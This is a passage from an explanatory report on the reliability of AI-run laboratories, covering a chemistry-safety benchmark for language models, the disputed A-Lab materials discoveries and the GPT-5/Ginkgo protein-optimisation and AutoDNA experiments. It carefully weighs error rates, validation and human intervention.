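| Predict the consequences of an unsafe action | DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% |

Models did better when the question named the unsafe action than when they had to find the hazards themselves, as a model planning an experiment usually must. On the hazard questions, models covered an average of 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the points about improper operation, which are the most relevant to writing a protocol.

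The hazard score also favors long answers, because it doesn't penalize wrong or trivial hazards. GPT-4o-mini ranked first partly because it listed more hazards. When Zhou and colleagues required models to list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini scored higher than it did.

The scoring gives every point in the reference answer equal weight, however serious the hazard. In the scenario with the open containers, the reference answer lists ignition of the vapour, burns, and health effects from breathing it. GPT-4o warned repeatedly of fire but covered only that one of the three points. An answer that mentioned burns and breathing but not fire would have scored twice as high. Zhou and colleagues are right that GPT-4o's warning was incomplete, but the score is a poor measure of which answer would have prevented the worst accident.

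Using ChemCrow, with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as its underlying models, slightly lowered accuracy on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and slightly improved the answers about scenarios, mainly those about consequences. Training helped more. Llama-3-8B improved by 5% to 10% after training on half of the questions, and nearly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at listing hazards in the other half.

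These scores don't measure the safety knowledge of models from late 2026. Newer models may do much better, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash at predicting consequences. The questions also test what a model knows when asked. A model that can list the dangers of heating toluene may still write a protocol that heats it in an open container, which is one reason to have a system outside the model enforce hard safety limits on its commands.

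### Why a score is not an error rate

A laboratory manager wants to know what share of plans would spoil an experiment or hurt someone. None of these scores measures that, even for a laboratory that uses the tested model.

An average doesn't show how errors cluster, as with the virus tests that all depended on one enzyme. If a model's 20-step plans contain one wrong step on average, every plan may have one wrong step and need correction, or one plan in 20 may be wrong at every step and the rest correct.

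The tests also use different requests and safeguards. AutoLabs's automated trials deliberately left out some settings and provided no answers to questions about them. A real chemist could usually answer those questions, so errors were more frequent in the trials than they would be in normal use. However, a working laboratory may request experiments very different from the five the team chose, and an error in a plan can affect every sample made from it.

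A laboratory can estimate its rate of serious planning errors by having a chemist who did not write the requests check a random sample of plans before they run. If the chemist finds no serious errors in 59 plans, the rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a series of clean runs. This assumes that the chemist misses nothing, but the engineer in the AutoLabs study missed stirring speeds and caps. Planting a few known errors among the plans would show how many the chemist catches.

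## Are the reported materials discoveries correct?

A laboratory can plan sensibly, run without faults and still misidentify what it has made. The most closely checked case is A-Lab, the robotic laboratory for inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In November 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that none of them was new. In 2026 *Nature* published a correction that lowered the count to 36 and changed the definition of "new".

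### From a predicted compound to a powder

A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. According to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the team started with compounds absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of known crystal structures, and kept those that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly so. They then removed any composition found in a handbook or in recipes that software had extracted from over 24,000 papers, which left 432 candidates. They expected 146 of these to survive in open air, and picked from them those whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

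For each target, A-Lab's software, trained on published recipes, proposes up to five sets of starting powders by analogy with similar known materials. A machine weighs out the powders, and a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol and ten ceramic balls for nine minutes. The slurry dries in a crucible, and a robot arm loads the crucible into a furnace, which holds the chosen temperature for four hours. After the sample cools, another machine grinds it and an arm places it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. If the target makes up half or less of the product, a selection algorithm that uses computed reaction energies proposes another recipe. A-Lab tried 353 recipes, and 30% produced their targets.

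### How X-rays identify a powder

Atoms in a crystal form layers that repeat at regular distances. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce one another only at certain angles, and the detector records a peak at each of these. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the first peak appears at the angle θ given by Bragg's law:

λ = 2d sin θ

Diffractometers report twice the angle between the X-ray beam and the layers of atoms. With the usual copper source, whose wavelength is 0.154 nanometres, layers 0.420 nanometres apart produce a peak at 21.1°. Researchers can therefore calculate the distances between layers from the peak positions. Peak heights depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

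A phase is a distinct crystalline substance. A furnace product often contains several phases, such as the target, by-products and leftover ingredients, and its diffraction pattern is the sum of their patterns. Phase identification means working out which phases together would produce the measured pattern. In A-Lab, a neural network first identifies the likely phases. Other software then calculates the pattern those phases would produce and adjusts quantities such as the distances between layers of atoms and the amount of each phase until it matches the measured pattern as closely as possible. This process is called Rietveld refinement, and the final amounts give the yield.

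A refinement includes only the phases on its list. Suppose a sample is 40% target, 20% by-product and 40% leftover ingredient, and the software misses the leftover ingredient. The listed phases must add up to 100%, so the target's share comes out at about 40/60, or 67%, and the laboratory records a success. Measured peaks that the calculated pattern doesn't reproduce are the warning sign.

A-Lab's refinement program had very little training for spotting such signs. In their supplement, Szymanski and colleagues describe training it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and testing it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It was rewarded for reducing the overall mismatch in as few steps as possible, but a single missing peak may prove that the phase is wrong while barely changing that mismatch.

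The software measures the neural network's confidence by running 100 versions of it, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and reporting the share that give the same answer. But all 100 learned from the same list of phases, so they can give the same wrong answer if the right one is missing from that list.

### The objections

Soon after the A-Lab paper was published, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, described "very serious problems" with it on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examines 43 compounds, including A-Lab's 41 and two more that the Berkeley team finished by hand. By its count, the target made up less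 than half of the product in seven of the 41.

That leaves 36 compounds that the original paper had classed as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits so badly that it is not evidence | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A disordered version is already known, and nothing shows that the new sample is ordered | 24 |
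| The compound is right but already in the ICSD | 3 |

One of the bad fits was for an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, where A-Lab's calculated pattern did not account for several strong peaks. Leeman and colleagues refitted the data and explained all the obvious peaks with two known compounds and two unreacted ingredients. The compound closest to the target made up only 21% of the sample.

The most common problem is mistaking known disordered compounds for new ordered ones. Chemists call a crystal disordered when two metals in it share the same positions at random instead of occupying separate positions in a regular arrangement. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because standard calculations cannot put a fraction of an atom in one place. A disordered compound that chemists have known for decades is therefore missing from the database, and a hypothetical ordered version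 looks like an undiscovered material. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach seems better suited to molecular compounds. Changing a molecule's composition usually causes an obvious change in its crystal structure, whereas some atoms in an inorganic solid can be replaced without changing its structure.

### One disputed compound

The simplest example is Mg₃NiO₄. A-Lab's own attempts to make it failed, but the team reground the product by hand, heated it again and counted the result as a success.

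The predicted crystal is ordered. Layers in which all the metal atoms are magnesium alternate with layers in which half are nickel, so the structure repeats every 0.420 nanometres and should give a diffraction peak at 21.1°. In the disordered version, every layer has the same average composition, so the structure repeats every 0.210 nanometres and the peak disappears. The measured diffraction pattern has no peak at 21.1°, and the structure file the team supplied with the paper also describes the disordered version.

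The sample nevertheless contained the right metals in the right proportions. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can form a single crystal with the metals mixed at random, and its full repeat distance (two layers) shrinks steadily from 0.4214 nanometres for pure magnesium oxide to 0.4172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample's value was 0.4203, so nickel's share of the metal atoms was about

(0.4214 − 0.4203)/(0.4214 − 0.4172) = 0.26

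The formula requires 0.25. The team made the intended mixture, but in a form that chemists have studied for many years. Szymanski and colleagues themselves now cite a 1992 paper on that form.

The corrected paper still counts Mg₃NiO₄ as a success after manual work, because its definition of success includes a disordered version with the same overall composition. Leeman and colleagues reject that definition because order affects magnetic, catalytic and other properties. If the claim is that experiment confirmed the prediction, they have the better argument, since nobody has shown that the predicted crystal exists.

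X-rays cannot settle every such case. Another target was an oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so the ordered and disordered versions give almost identical patterns. Chemists described the disordered version in 1986, and Leeman and colleagues prefer this known compound as the simpler explanation. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't prove that the sample was disordered.

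### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he also accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the fits were crude, but not to cases where a crude fit led to a misidentified phase.

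The formal correction came more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked this work. The re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also reduced the number of targets from 58 to 57 by removing an oxide of zinc, chromium and iron, because the training data had included it by mistake.

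| Count | Compounds made | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| After removing the compound in the training data | 40 | 57 | 70% |
| Corrected paper, which also excludes the four inconclusive cases | 36 | 57 | 63% |
| Leeman and colleagues | 3 | 58 | 5% |

(The corrected 36 are not the same 36 that the critics examined, which included the two compounds finished by hand.)

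"Inconclusive" means that X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known phases, so the reported discovery may still be correct. If both explanations fit the data equally well, the measurement does not change their relative odds. A chemist who thought beforehand that the known phase was four times as likely as the target should still think so afterwards, giving the target a 20% chance.

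For the other 36, the team found that it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This is a much better test than a low mismatch because it compares the target with known alternatives. The team also had the original measurements, whereas Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct them from published graphs, which they acknowledge lowered the data quality. The re-analysis therefore deserves more weight on which phases fit, even though the team was judging its own work. It doesn't settle the whole dispute, because the two groups can agree about what is in a crucible and still disagree about whether to count it. A sample with a confirmed target also isn't necessarily pure, and Szymanski and colleagues note that many of the 36 contain prominent by-products.

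### What "novel" meant

The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The corrected title replaces "novel" with "inorganic", and in the correction the team explains that it had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. A compound that is new only to the platform isn't a discovery, but it is useful for testing a recipe planner, because the software can't copy a recipe it was never given.

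The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of the 42 targets that it doesn't list as failed. The other four are the best candidates for new compounds, but the evidence for them is among the weakest. Leeman and colleagues had dismissed the original fits for three of them as too poor to use, and found that the fourth would have almost the same pattern as a known nickel phosphate.

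The earlier reports also help A-Lab's case, because a compound that another laboratory has already made can certainly exist. The strongest example is CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate. A-Lab's first four recipes produced mostly glass, and at a lower temperature the reactions stalled at two intermediate compounds that barely react with each other. The selection algorithm then chose other combinations of ingredients, one of which avoided those intermediates and reached a yield of 75%. Leeman and colleagues find this result convincing. In 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, mineralogists reported the same compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite. Of the 43 compounds, this is probably the closest to a real discovery.

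### Which errors a robot's log can reveal

An execution error occurs when the machines don't do what the protocol specifies. In A-Lab's log, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average exception rate of about 3.9% over 18 months and 2,455 samples. Mechanical problems, such as an arm failing to pick up an object, caused 89% of the exceptions, and communication faults caused the rest. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. Each exception pauses the task until a person deals with it. If the 3.9% applies separately to each of the five tasks named in the log, and exceptions are independent, about 18% of samples need human intervention at least once.

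The log can't show a fault that no sensor detected, or a change that happens after the robot has done everything correctly. In attempts to make a calcium chromium phosphate, part of the phosphate ingredient evaporated in the furnace. The recorded powder weights would not have shown this loss. The team found it by measuring the elements in the product, which had 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66.

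In an error of interpretation, the measurement is sound but the software or a person draws the wrong conclusion from it. The log shows no warning, but it contains the measured pattern and the list of phases, which a chemist can use to find the mistake. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) uses A-Lab to illustrate the danger of systems that are hard to inspect. But Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues could see from the published graphs that something was wrong, without access to the software or the samples. This suggests that publishing the raw data matters at least as much as explaining the neural network.

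An error of description is a written claim that goes beyond the result, such as calling a known compound "novel". A robot's log can't reveal that error, so someone has to search the literature, including reports of disordered versions of the compound under different formulas. Such errors are also hard to remove. The PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still has a one-line summary with the old figures of 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

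### Stronger evidence since 2023

The clearest improvement is the re-analysis, which compares each target with known phases and allows for an undecided result, but people did it by hand. Software that automated it would need to include disordered structures among its candidates and give each candidate a reliable probability. A laboratory could check those probabilities much as it checks a surrogate model's standard deviations. Experts should confirm about 90 of every 100 identifications made with 90% confidence.

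Accurate identification matters even more when software reasons from the results. A newer version of the laboratory, A-Lab GPSS, handles powders that degrade in air. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (2026), by Ceder and co-authors, describes using agents to design the lab's experiments through explicit steps of reasoning. If a phase is misidentified, such an agent may base its next hypothesis on a reaction that never happened.

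Additional measurements can resolve many of the ambiguous cases. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so neutron diffraction can often distinguish elements that scatter X-rays almost equally. X-ray diffraction from a single crystal gives a much more reliable structure than diffraction from a powder, if someone can grow the crystal. Elemental analysis shows whether the composition is right, but in a mixed sample it has to be done on individual grains, because an average over the whole powder could match the target by chance. Szymanski and colleagues recommend adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories. Sometimes an X-ray scan over a wider range of angles would be enough. A-Lab's scans began at 10°, but the peak that would show ordering in an oxide of magnesium, vanadium and copper lies at 9.3°.

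The re-analysis checked the original measurements but didn't make the compounds again. Another laboratory following the same recipe would use different powders, furnaces and instruments, so it could expose errors that every A-Lab sample shared. Outside work on individual targets already shows why this is worthwhile. Leeman and colleagues cite a preprint by Yamamoto and colleagues on Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, one of the compounds that A-Lab reported making. Yamamoto's group also obtained a compound of this composition, but found that its layers were stacked in a different sequence from the predicted one.

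## How reliable are autonomous laboratories in biotechnology?

Delays can change the result of a biology experiment because living cells keep growing, ageing and responding to their surroundings while they wait. Most of A-Lab's powders, by contrast, could wait in a rack until a furnace was free. The preprint *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols as persistent problems in biological experiments.

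### What makes biology harder to automate

Cells vary even when a robot treats them identically. Two cultures grown from the same frozen stock may contain cells of different ages or with new mutations, and their results will differ. This variation makes small improvements hard to detect. If repeated measurements typically differ from their average by 5%, a laboratory needs five or six replicates of each recipe for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two recipes. If the measurements typically vary by 20% instead, it needs about 64 replicates of each.

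Contamination is worse in biology because contaminants can multiply, unlike dust in a crucible. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could have over 16 million descendants after eight hours. A reading from the contaminated culture may still look plausible, even though it measures the wrong organism.

Results also take longer to arrive in biotechnology. PoLARIS, the flow laboratory in North Carolina, averaged one experiment every six minutes, but a reaction that makes protein may take 20 hours and a cell culture may take weeks. If a stock solution goes bad, a biotechnology laboratory can start many more experiments with it before the first poor result comes back.

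A batch effect is a difference shared by all the samples that a laboratory handles together. Suppose Monday's plate uses a more active enzyme and makes 20% more protein. The optimiser will score Monday's recipes too highly. Replicates on the same plate can't reveal the error, so laboratories usually put the same control recipe on every plate and compare the other recipes with it.

The best-known autonomous laboratories in biotechnology avoid some of these problems by working with DNA, proteins and cell extracts instead of living cells. Tobias and Wahab describe one exception, a 2022 system that searched for better ways to turn stem cells into retinal cells. They were impressed that it handled mammalian cells for a long time without contaminating them.

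### GPT-5 and 480 plates of protein

In cell-free protein synthesis, staff break bacteria open and keep the lysate, the liquid that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add salts, building blocks, an energy source and DNA that encodes the desired protein. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo reported an attempt to make the process cheaper. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the recipes and Ginkgo's robots in Boston tested them. The test protein, sfGFP, glows green, so an instrument can estimate how much was made from its brightness.

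GPT-5 designed one plate of 384 small wells at a time. A plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of purified sfGFP for calibration. Each 20-microlitre reaction contained 9 microlitres of lysate, DNA and a basic buffer in fixed amounts, and GPT-5 decided how to fill the other 11. The robots mixed the reactions, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Software returned the protein yields to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

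According to the paper, the project took six months and used more than 580 plates. Its six rounds covered 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes, although the counts for the individual rounds add up to only 28,008. Press accounts differ. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months, which is the time for the last three rounds, and more than 36,000 recipes, which is the total for the whole project. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) gives six months and more than 30,000 experiments.

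### What the validation screened out

A program built with Pydantic, a data-checking tool, tested each design against fixed rules before it reached the robots. The rules covered plate layout, controls, number of replicates, available reagents and permitted volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as each round needed because some failed this check. Smith and colleagues don't report how many failed, so their study doesn't show how often GPT-5's mistakes would have reached the robots without the program.

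GPT-5 also had fewer chances to make mistakes than the models that write whole protocols, because Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and GPT-5 only filled in the amounts.

Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws that were discovered after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the total volume came to more than 20 microlitres. The team added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 wrote code that converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Only glucose and ribose from GPT-5's reagent list reached the wells, and the plate made no protein.

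Smith and colleagues conclude that such errors were rare, affecting under 1% of plates. People found them in two of 480 plates (0.4%), and the true rate could be as high as 1.3% at 95% confidence. However, these figures cover only the kinds of errors that people noticed. A plate with no protein is easy to spot, but if a conversion error had merely halved one ingredient, the reactions would probably still have made some protein, and the result would have been recorded as a mediocre recipe.

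The team also had another language model score the designs in the role of a senior scientist. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving during two rounds that had no scoring. The fixed rules blocked some designs the robots could not have run, but there is no clear evidence that the model's reviews helped.

### What people did

Smith and colleagues state that human intervention was "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and supplies. However, according to the paper's list of contributions, eight people loaded and unloaded the machines or did manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Others grew the bacteria, made the lysate and purified the protein for calibration. Smith and colleagues don't report how many hours these people worked or how often someone had to rescue a run.

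People also changed the experiment. When GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, staff had it rank them and bought those that were commercially available. After the third round, they switched to a different piece of DNA and improved how they made the lysate. They chose which of the best recipes to retest and did the final tests in tubes by hand. That puts the laboratory at about level 3 on the autonomy scale, with people adjusting its limits along the way.

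### How replicates and controls behaved

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the average. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged in its notes that replicates on the same plate had CVs above 40%. Staff traced part of the problem to the stock solutions. They diluted some so that the dispenser, which uses sound to eject droplets, could transfer them more accurately, and they changed others that tended to form solid particles. After these changes, the median CV was 17%, and 90% of the initially screened plates were under 30%.

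That is a real improvement, but measurements with a CV of 17% are still noisy. With four replicates per recipe, a difference of up to about 24% between two recipes could easily be due to chance. Among thousands of recipes, chance can produce even larger differences. If all 7,809 recipes in the last round had been equally good, the one with the luckiest measurements would still have appeared about 30% better than average. It was therefore essential that the team retested its best recipes.

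Each plate had positive and negative controls, and the robots measured the glow before incubation to confirm that the calibration protein and the lysate were present. This is a good way to catch a missing ingredient, because the reading comes 20 hours before the result. The paper doesn't summarise how much the controls varied from plate to plate, which would show how large the batch effects were.

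Scheduling was one possible source of batch effects. When the laboratory was busy, some reactions ran for up to 30 hours instead of 20, and some plates were shaken for only six hours. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 received the protein yields without the actual reaction times, so it could not distinguish the effect of a better recipe from that of a longer reaction. From the fourth round, it also received those times, the control readings, the reagents' lot numbers and any recorded pipetting errors.

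### What the 40% saving compares

The benchmark was a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, which made sfGFP for $698 per gram. The cheapest new recipe made it for $422 per gram, 40% less, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more than the benchmark's 2.39. Both comparisons use reactions in 2-millilitre tubes. The table shows the benchmark and the six best new recipes, with the standard deviation after each yield.

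| Recipe | Cost per gram | Yield in tubes (g/L) | Yield in 384-well plates (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $698 | 2.39 ± 0.28 | About 0.25 |
| A | $422 | 3.04 ± 0.30 | 0.29 ± 0.01 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 ± 0.27 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.38 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 ± 0.19 | 0.49 ± 0.05 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.58 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 ± 0.27 | 0.53 ± 0.07 |

All six new recipes beat the benchmark in tubes, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky measurement. But Smith and colleagues took the benchmark's figures from the Stanford group's publication and did not run the benchmark recipe with their own lysate. If Ginkgo's lysate was more productive than the Stanford group's, it would have raised the yield of all six recipes, and might have raised the benchmark's too.

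Judging by the cost figures, GPT-5's recipes account for only part of the saving. A litre of recipe A costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the benchmark. Roughly five-sixths of that difference comes from using less lysate and less DNA, and the amounts of both were fixed in the standard reactions, whatever GPT-5 chose. The rest of the saving per gram comes from the higher yield. GPT-5's choices may well explain much of that yield, which recipe A achieved with less lysate, but nobody can say how much without a side-by-side test.

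Performance jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 first had the improved lysate and DNA, internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and the Stanford group's paper. Because these changes came together, the timing doesn't help to separate their effects. GPT-5 had suggested several of that paper's ingredients before receiving it, which is evidence that it contributed useful ideas of its own. The study didn't compare GPT-5 with a standard optimiser or with random recipes.

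The plates were also an imperfect substitute for the tubes. Of the six recipes, A had the lowest yield in plates but tied for the highest in tubes, while E had the highest in plates but nearly the lowest in tubes. Smith and colleagues think this is mainly because reactions in tubes get more oxygen. As with Ada's pseudomobility, a laboratory can measure a substitute accurately and still rank the candidates wrongly for the conditions that matter.

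The saving applies to one protein. When the team tried recipe E on 12 others, a standard gel test detected six and a more sensitive test detected nine.

All the authors work or used to work for the two companies, which also funded the study. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal". His opinion matters because his laboratory set the benchmark, but it doesn't replicate the result.

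### AutoDNA: from a request to an experiment

AutoDNA, the Shanghai system, covers a much wider range of procedures. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. According to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), the system's agents divide an experiment into searching the literature, selecting reagents, designing the procedure, writing code, running the instruments and analysing the results. They control more than 20 types of instrument, each with a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way to operate it from code.

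Freedom Bunker's *China's New 'AutoDNA' AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists four tests of AutoDNA from the *Nature* paper. AutoDNA matched the yields of expert-optimised DNA synthesis, used scheduling to run several procedures at once 3.2 times faster, stored and recovered digital data, and identified a cancer mutation that a clinic had already detected.

The 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues describes some mistakes that the agents corrected. When asked to test samples for a particular DNA sequence, the agent that writes code left out a step that moves reagent into the tubes, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. The agent found the omission by checking its code against the instrument descriptions. It also added a command to close the tubes' lids before heating, which the request had not mentioned. In another test, the system found that a heater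 was already in use and rewrote the procedure for a different instrument that could hold the same temperature.

All of these were problems with the plan, not physical faults such as a clogged pipette or a degraded enzyme.

### How the comparisons with experts worked

Wu and colleagues ran the DNA test on eight samples, both automatically and by hand. The readings were statistically equivalent, and both methods classified the same samples as positive. The comparison is fair because people and machines tested the same material, but eight samples are too few to reliably detect an error that affects one sample in 50.

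The comparison with experts is less direct for DNA synthesis. The method builds a strand one base (one DNA letter) at a time, and some copies miss a base in each cycle. AutoDNA increased the yield per cycle from 93% to about 98% by changing the washing solution, adding a detergent and raising the concentrations of several ingredients. In a separate check it averaged 97.7%, similar to a published result that experts had reached by hand. Those experts worked in a different laboratory at a different time, so the figures show that AutoDNA reached a good standard, but not that it would match the experts under the same conditions.

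Small differences in yield per cycle matter because they compound, just as errors do across the steps of a run. A yield of 93% per cycle leaves 56% of eight-base strands complete, while 97.7% leaves 83%. For strands of 100 bases, a yield of 97.7% per cycle would leave about 10% complete.

### Why the stored message came back exactly

AutoDNA exactly recovered a message stored in DNA after 11,382 operations. DNA storage has two ways to tolerate errors, so this result doesn't show that the chemistry was error-free.

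Sequencing redundancy is one reason a message can be recovered even when some DNA strands are faulty. A tube contains many copies of each strand, and the sequencer reads enough of them that the correct copies outnumber a rare faulty one. Wu and colleagues' earlier version of the test, which took 163 hours and 9,365 operations, also recovered its message, using 78 strands of eight bases each. If 83% of the copies of every strand were correct and the sequencer read one copy of each, the chance of getting all 78 right would be about one in two million. If it read 21 copies of each and took the majority result, the chance would be about 98%.

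If a pipette fails to deliver the enzyme in one cycle, nearly every copy of the strand will lack the same base, so extra readings don't help.

The other is an error-correcting code, which adds calculated bases that let software find or repair damage. In the earlier test, each strand had four bases to mark its position in the message, three to carry data and one for error correction. If at most one base is wrong, there are 25 possibilities (no error, or one of three wrong bases in any of eight positions). A single extra base has only four values, so it can reveal an error but usually can't identify it. Most of the design's tolerance for errors must therefore have come from the many copies.

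If the *Nature* version used a similar code, exact recovery is strong evidence against large failures, such as a missed ingredient that ruined every copy of a strand, but weak evidence about small ones. In the earlier work, about 2.4% of bases went missing, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the magnetic beads holding the DNA were clumping. The fault remained, but the code's redundancy kept the resulting errors out of the recovered message.

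### What AutoDNA's staff did

Freedom Bunker reports that people stepped in only to restock reagents and service the hardware. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), which gives a fuller account of the *Nature* paper, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, refilled the supplies, helped with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

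Those last two tasks matter most for judging reliability. The equipment failures count as interventions, and if people interpreted a result, the test can't show that the software would have done so correctly. According to Turner, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

### Proteins and yeast

SAMPLE, the enzyme-designing software from Philip Romero's group, had a narrower task. According to Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins*, SAMPLE started with 34 DNA fragments, which can combine to make 1,352 different proteins, and heat-tolerance measurements for six of them. Robots assembled the DNA for each chosen protein, produced the protein in a cell-free mixture and tested it at a range of temperatures.

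This assay should tolerate small dispensing errors well. If a well receives 10% less enzyme, the activity will be lower at every temperature, but it will still drop off at about the same temperature. A complete failure is more dangerous, because if the robots don't assemble the gene, no enzyme is made and the result looks the same as for a protein that doesn't work. To tell the two apart, a laboratory has to check after each stage that the DNA and the protein are present, and repeat the experiment if they aren't.

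Jacob Rapp, who worked on SAMPLE, told Chemistry World that it was the first system to remove people completely from the engineering loop. His claim refers to choosing the proteins and passing on the results. People had prepared the fragments in advance, and the robots belonged to a commercial cloud laboratory, where technicians usually do some of the work.

Success rates in this field also reflect both the quality of the designs and the reliability of the experiments. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a laboratory where the share of useful variants rose from about 60% to 70% over three rounds. Either better designs or fewer failed experiments would raise this figure.

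Experiments with yeast again raise the problems of working with living cells. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Ross King's group has continued the work it began with Adam. *Genesis-DB* describes a database for Genesis, a robot scientist that grows yeast in tiny vessels with a constant supply of nutrients. The database supports models of how yeast genes regulate one another. Adam had no such model, so it mistook a regulatory gene for one that encodes an enzyme.

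With a better model, software can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. The Chalmers system generated 1,933, and the laboratory tested only a few. The rest are unconfirmed, however sound their logic. The success rate of the tested hypotheses would apply to the rest only if the team had picked the tested ones at random, and laboratories have good reasons to start with those that look most likely or are easiest to test.

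### How the evidence compares

AutoDNA has the broadest range of tasks, since it synthesises, copies, tests and sequences DNA, but its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. The OpenAI and Ginkgo system ran one kind of experiment on 480 plates, which makes its failure rate easier to estimate. AutoDNA's long storage run involved many different operations, but there are too few complete runs to estimate how often a run fails.

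The storage test has a known right answer, so comparing the decoded sentence with the original reveals any silent failure that damages the message. The protein study lacks this check because nobody knows in advance how much protein a new recipe should make. A laboratory that normally does open-ended work could check for silent failures by regularly running a task whose answer it already knows.

None of the accounts of these systems gives a full count of interventions. The OpenAI and Ginkgo paper gives no figure, and Turner mentions only "a few" equipment failures at AutoDNA. Neither system can therefore be compared with A-Lab, whose builders published an exception rate.

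Independent replication is also missing, and reviews can make older evidence look stronger than it is. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* states that manual experiments confirmed Adam's conclusions, but Adam's builders reported manual support for only three of its 12 confirmed hypotheses. AutoDNA's code and sequencing data are public, so outsiders can check the analysis, but repeating the experiments would require comparable instruments. The protein result is much easier to check. The paper gives the recipes, and any laboratory that makes its own lysate could mix recipe A and the Stanford benchmark by hand, in the same kind of tube, and compare them the next day.

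## How reliable is AI in industrial production?

When GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong, Ginkgo's laboratory lost one of 480 plates and carried on. A factory that makes a similar mistake may lose a whole batch or ship a defective one. Factories repeat one recipe within narrow limits, often for months without stopping. Their staff can also test the product against a specification set in advance, whereas open-ended research usually has no known right answer to check against.

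The narrow range makes prediction easier, since the model only has to predict what happens near the normal settings, but it also makes the training data less informative. If operators always open a steam valve when the weather turns cold, nobody can tell from the plant's records which effects came from the valve and which from the cold. A model trained on those records may predict well while the operators keep their habit, then fail when it controls the valve itself.

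Small errors also matter more, because production repeats them across many units. If tablet weights are normally distributed around the target and the permitted range extends three standard deviations either side, about 270 tablets in a batch of 100,000 will fall outside it. If a controller's error shifts the average weight by one standard deviation, the number rises to about 2,300, although most tablets are still within the range.

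In biotechnology, self-driving laboratories use about 1 to 250 millilitres per experiment, while larger-scale processes use up to 200,000 litres, according to *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation* (Helleckes, Putz and colleagues, 2026). A bad decision in the largest tank therefore spoils at least 800,000 times as much material as the same decision in the laboratory.

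### Feedback, prediction and reward

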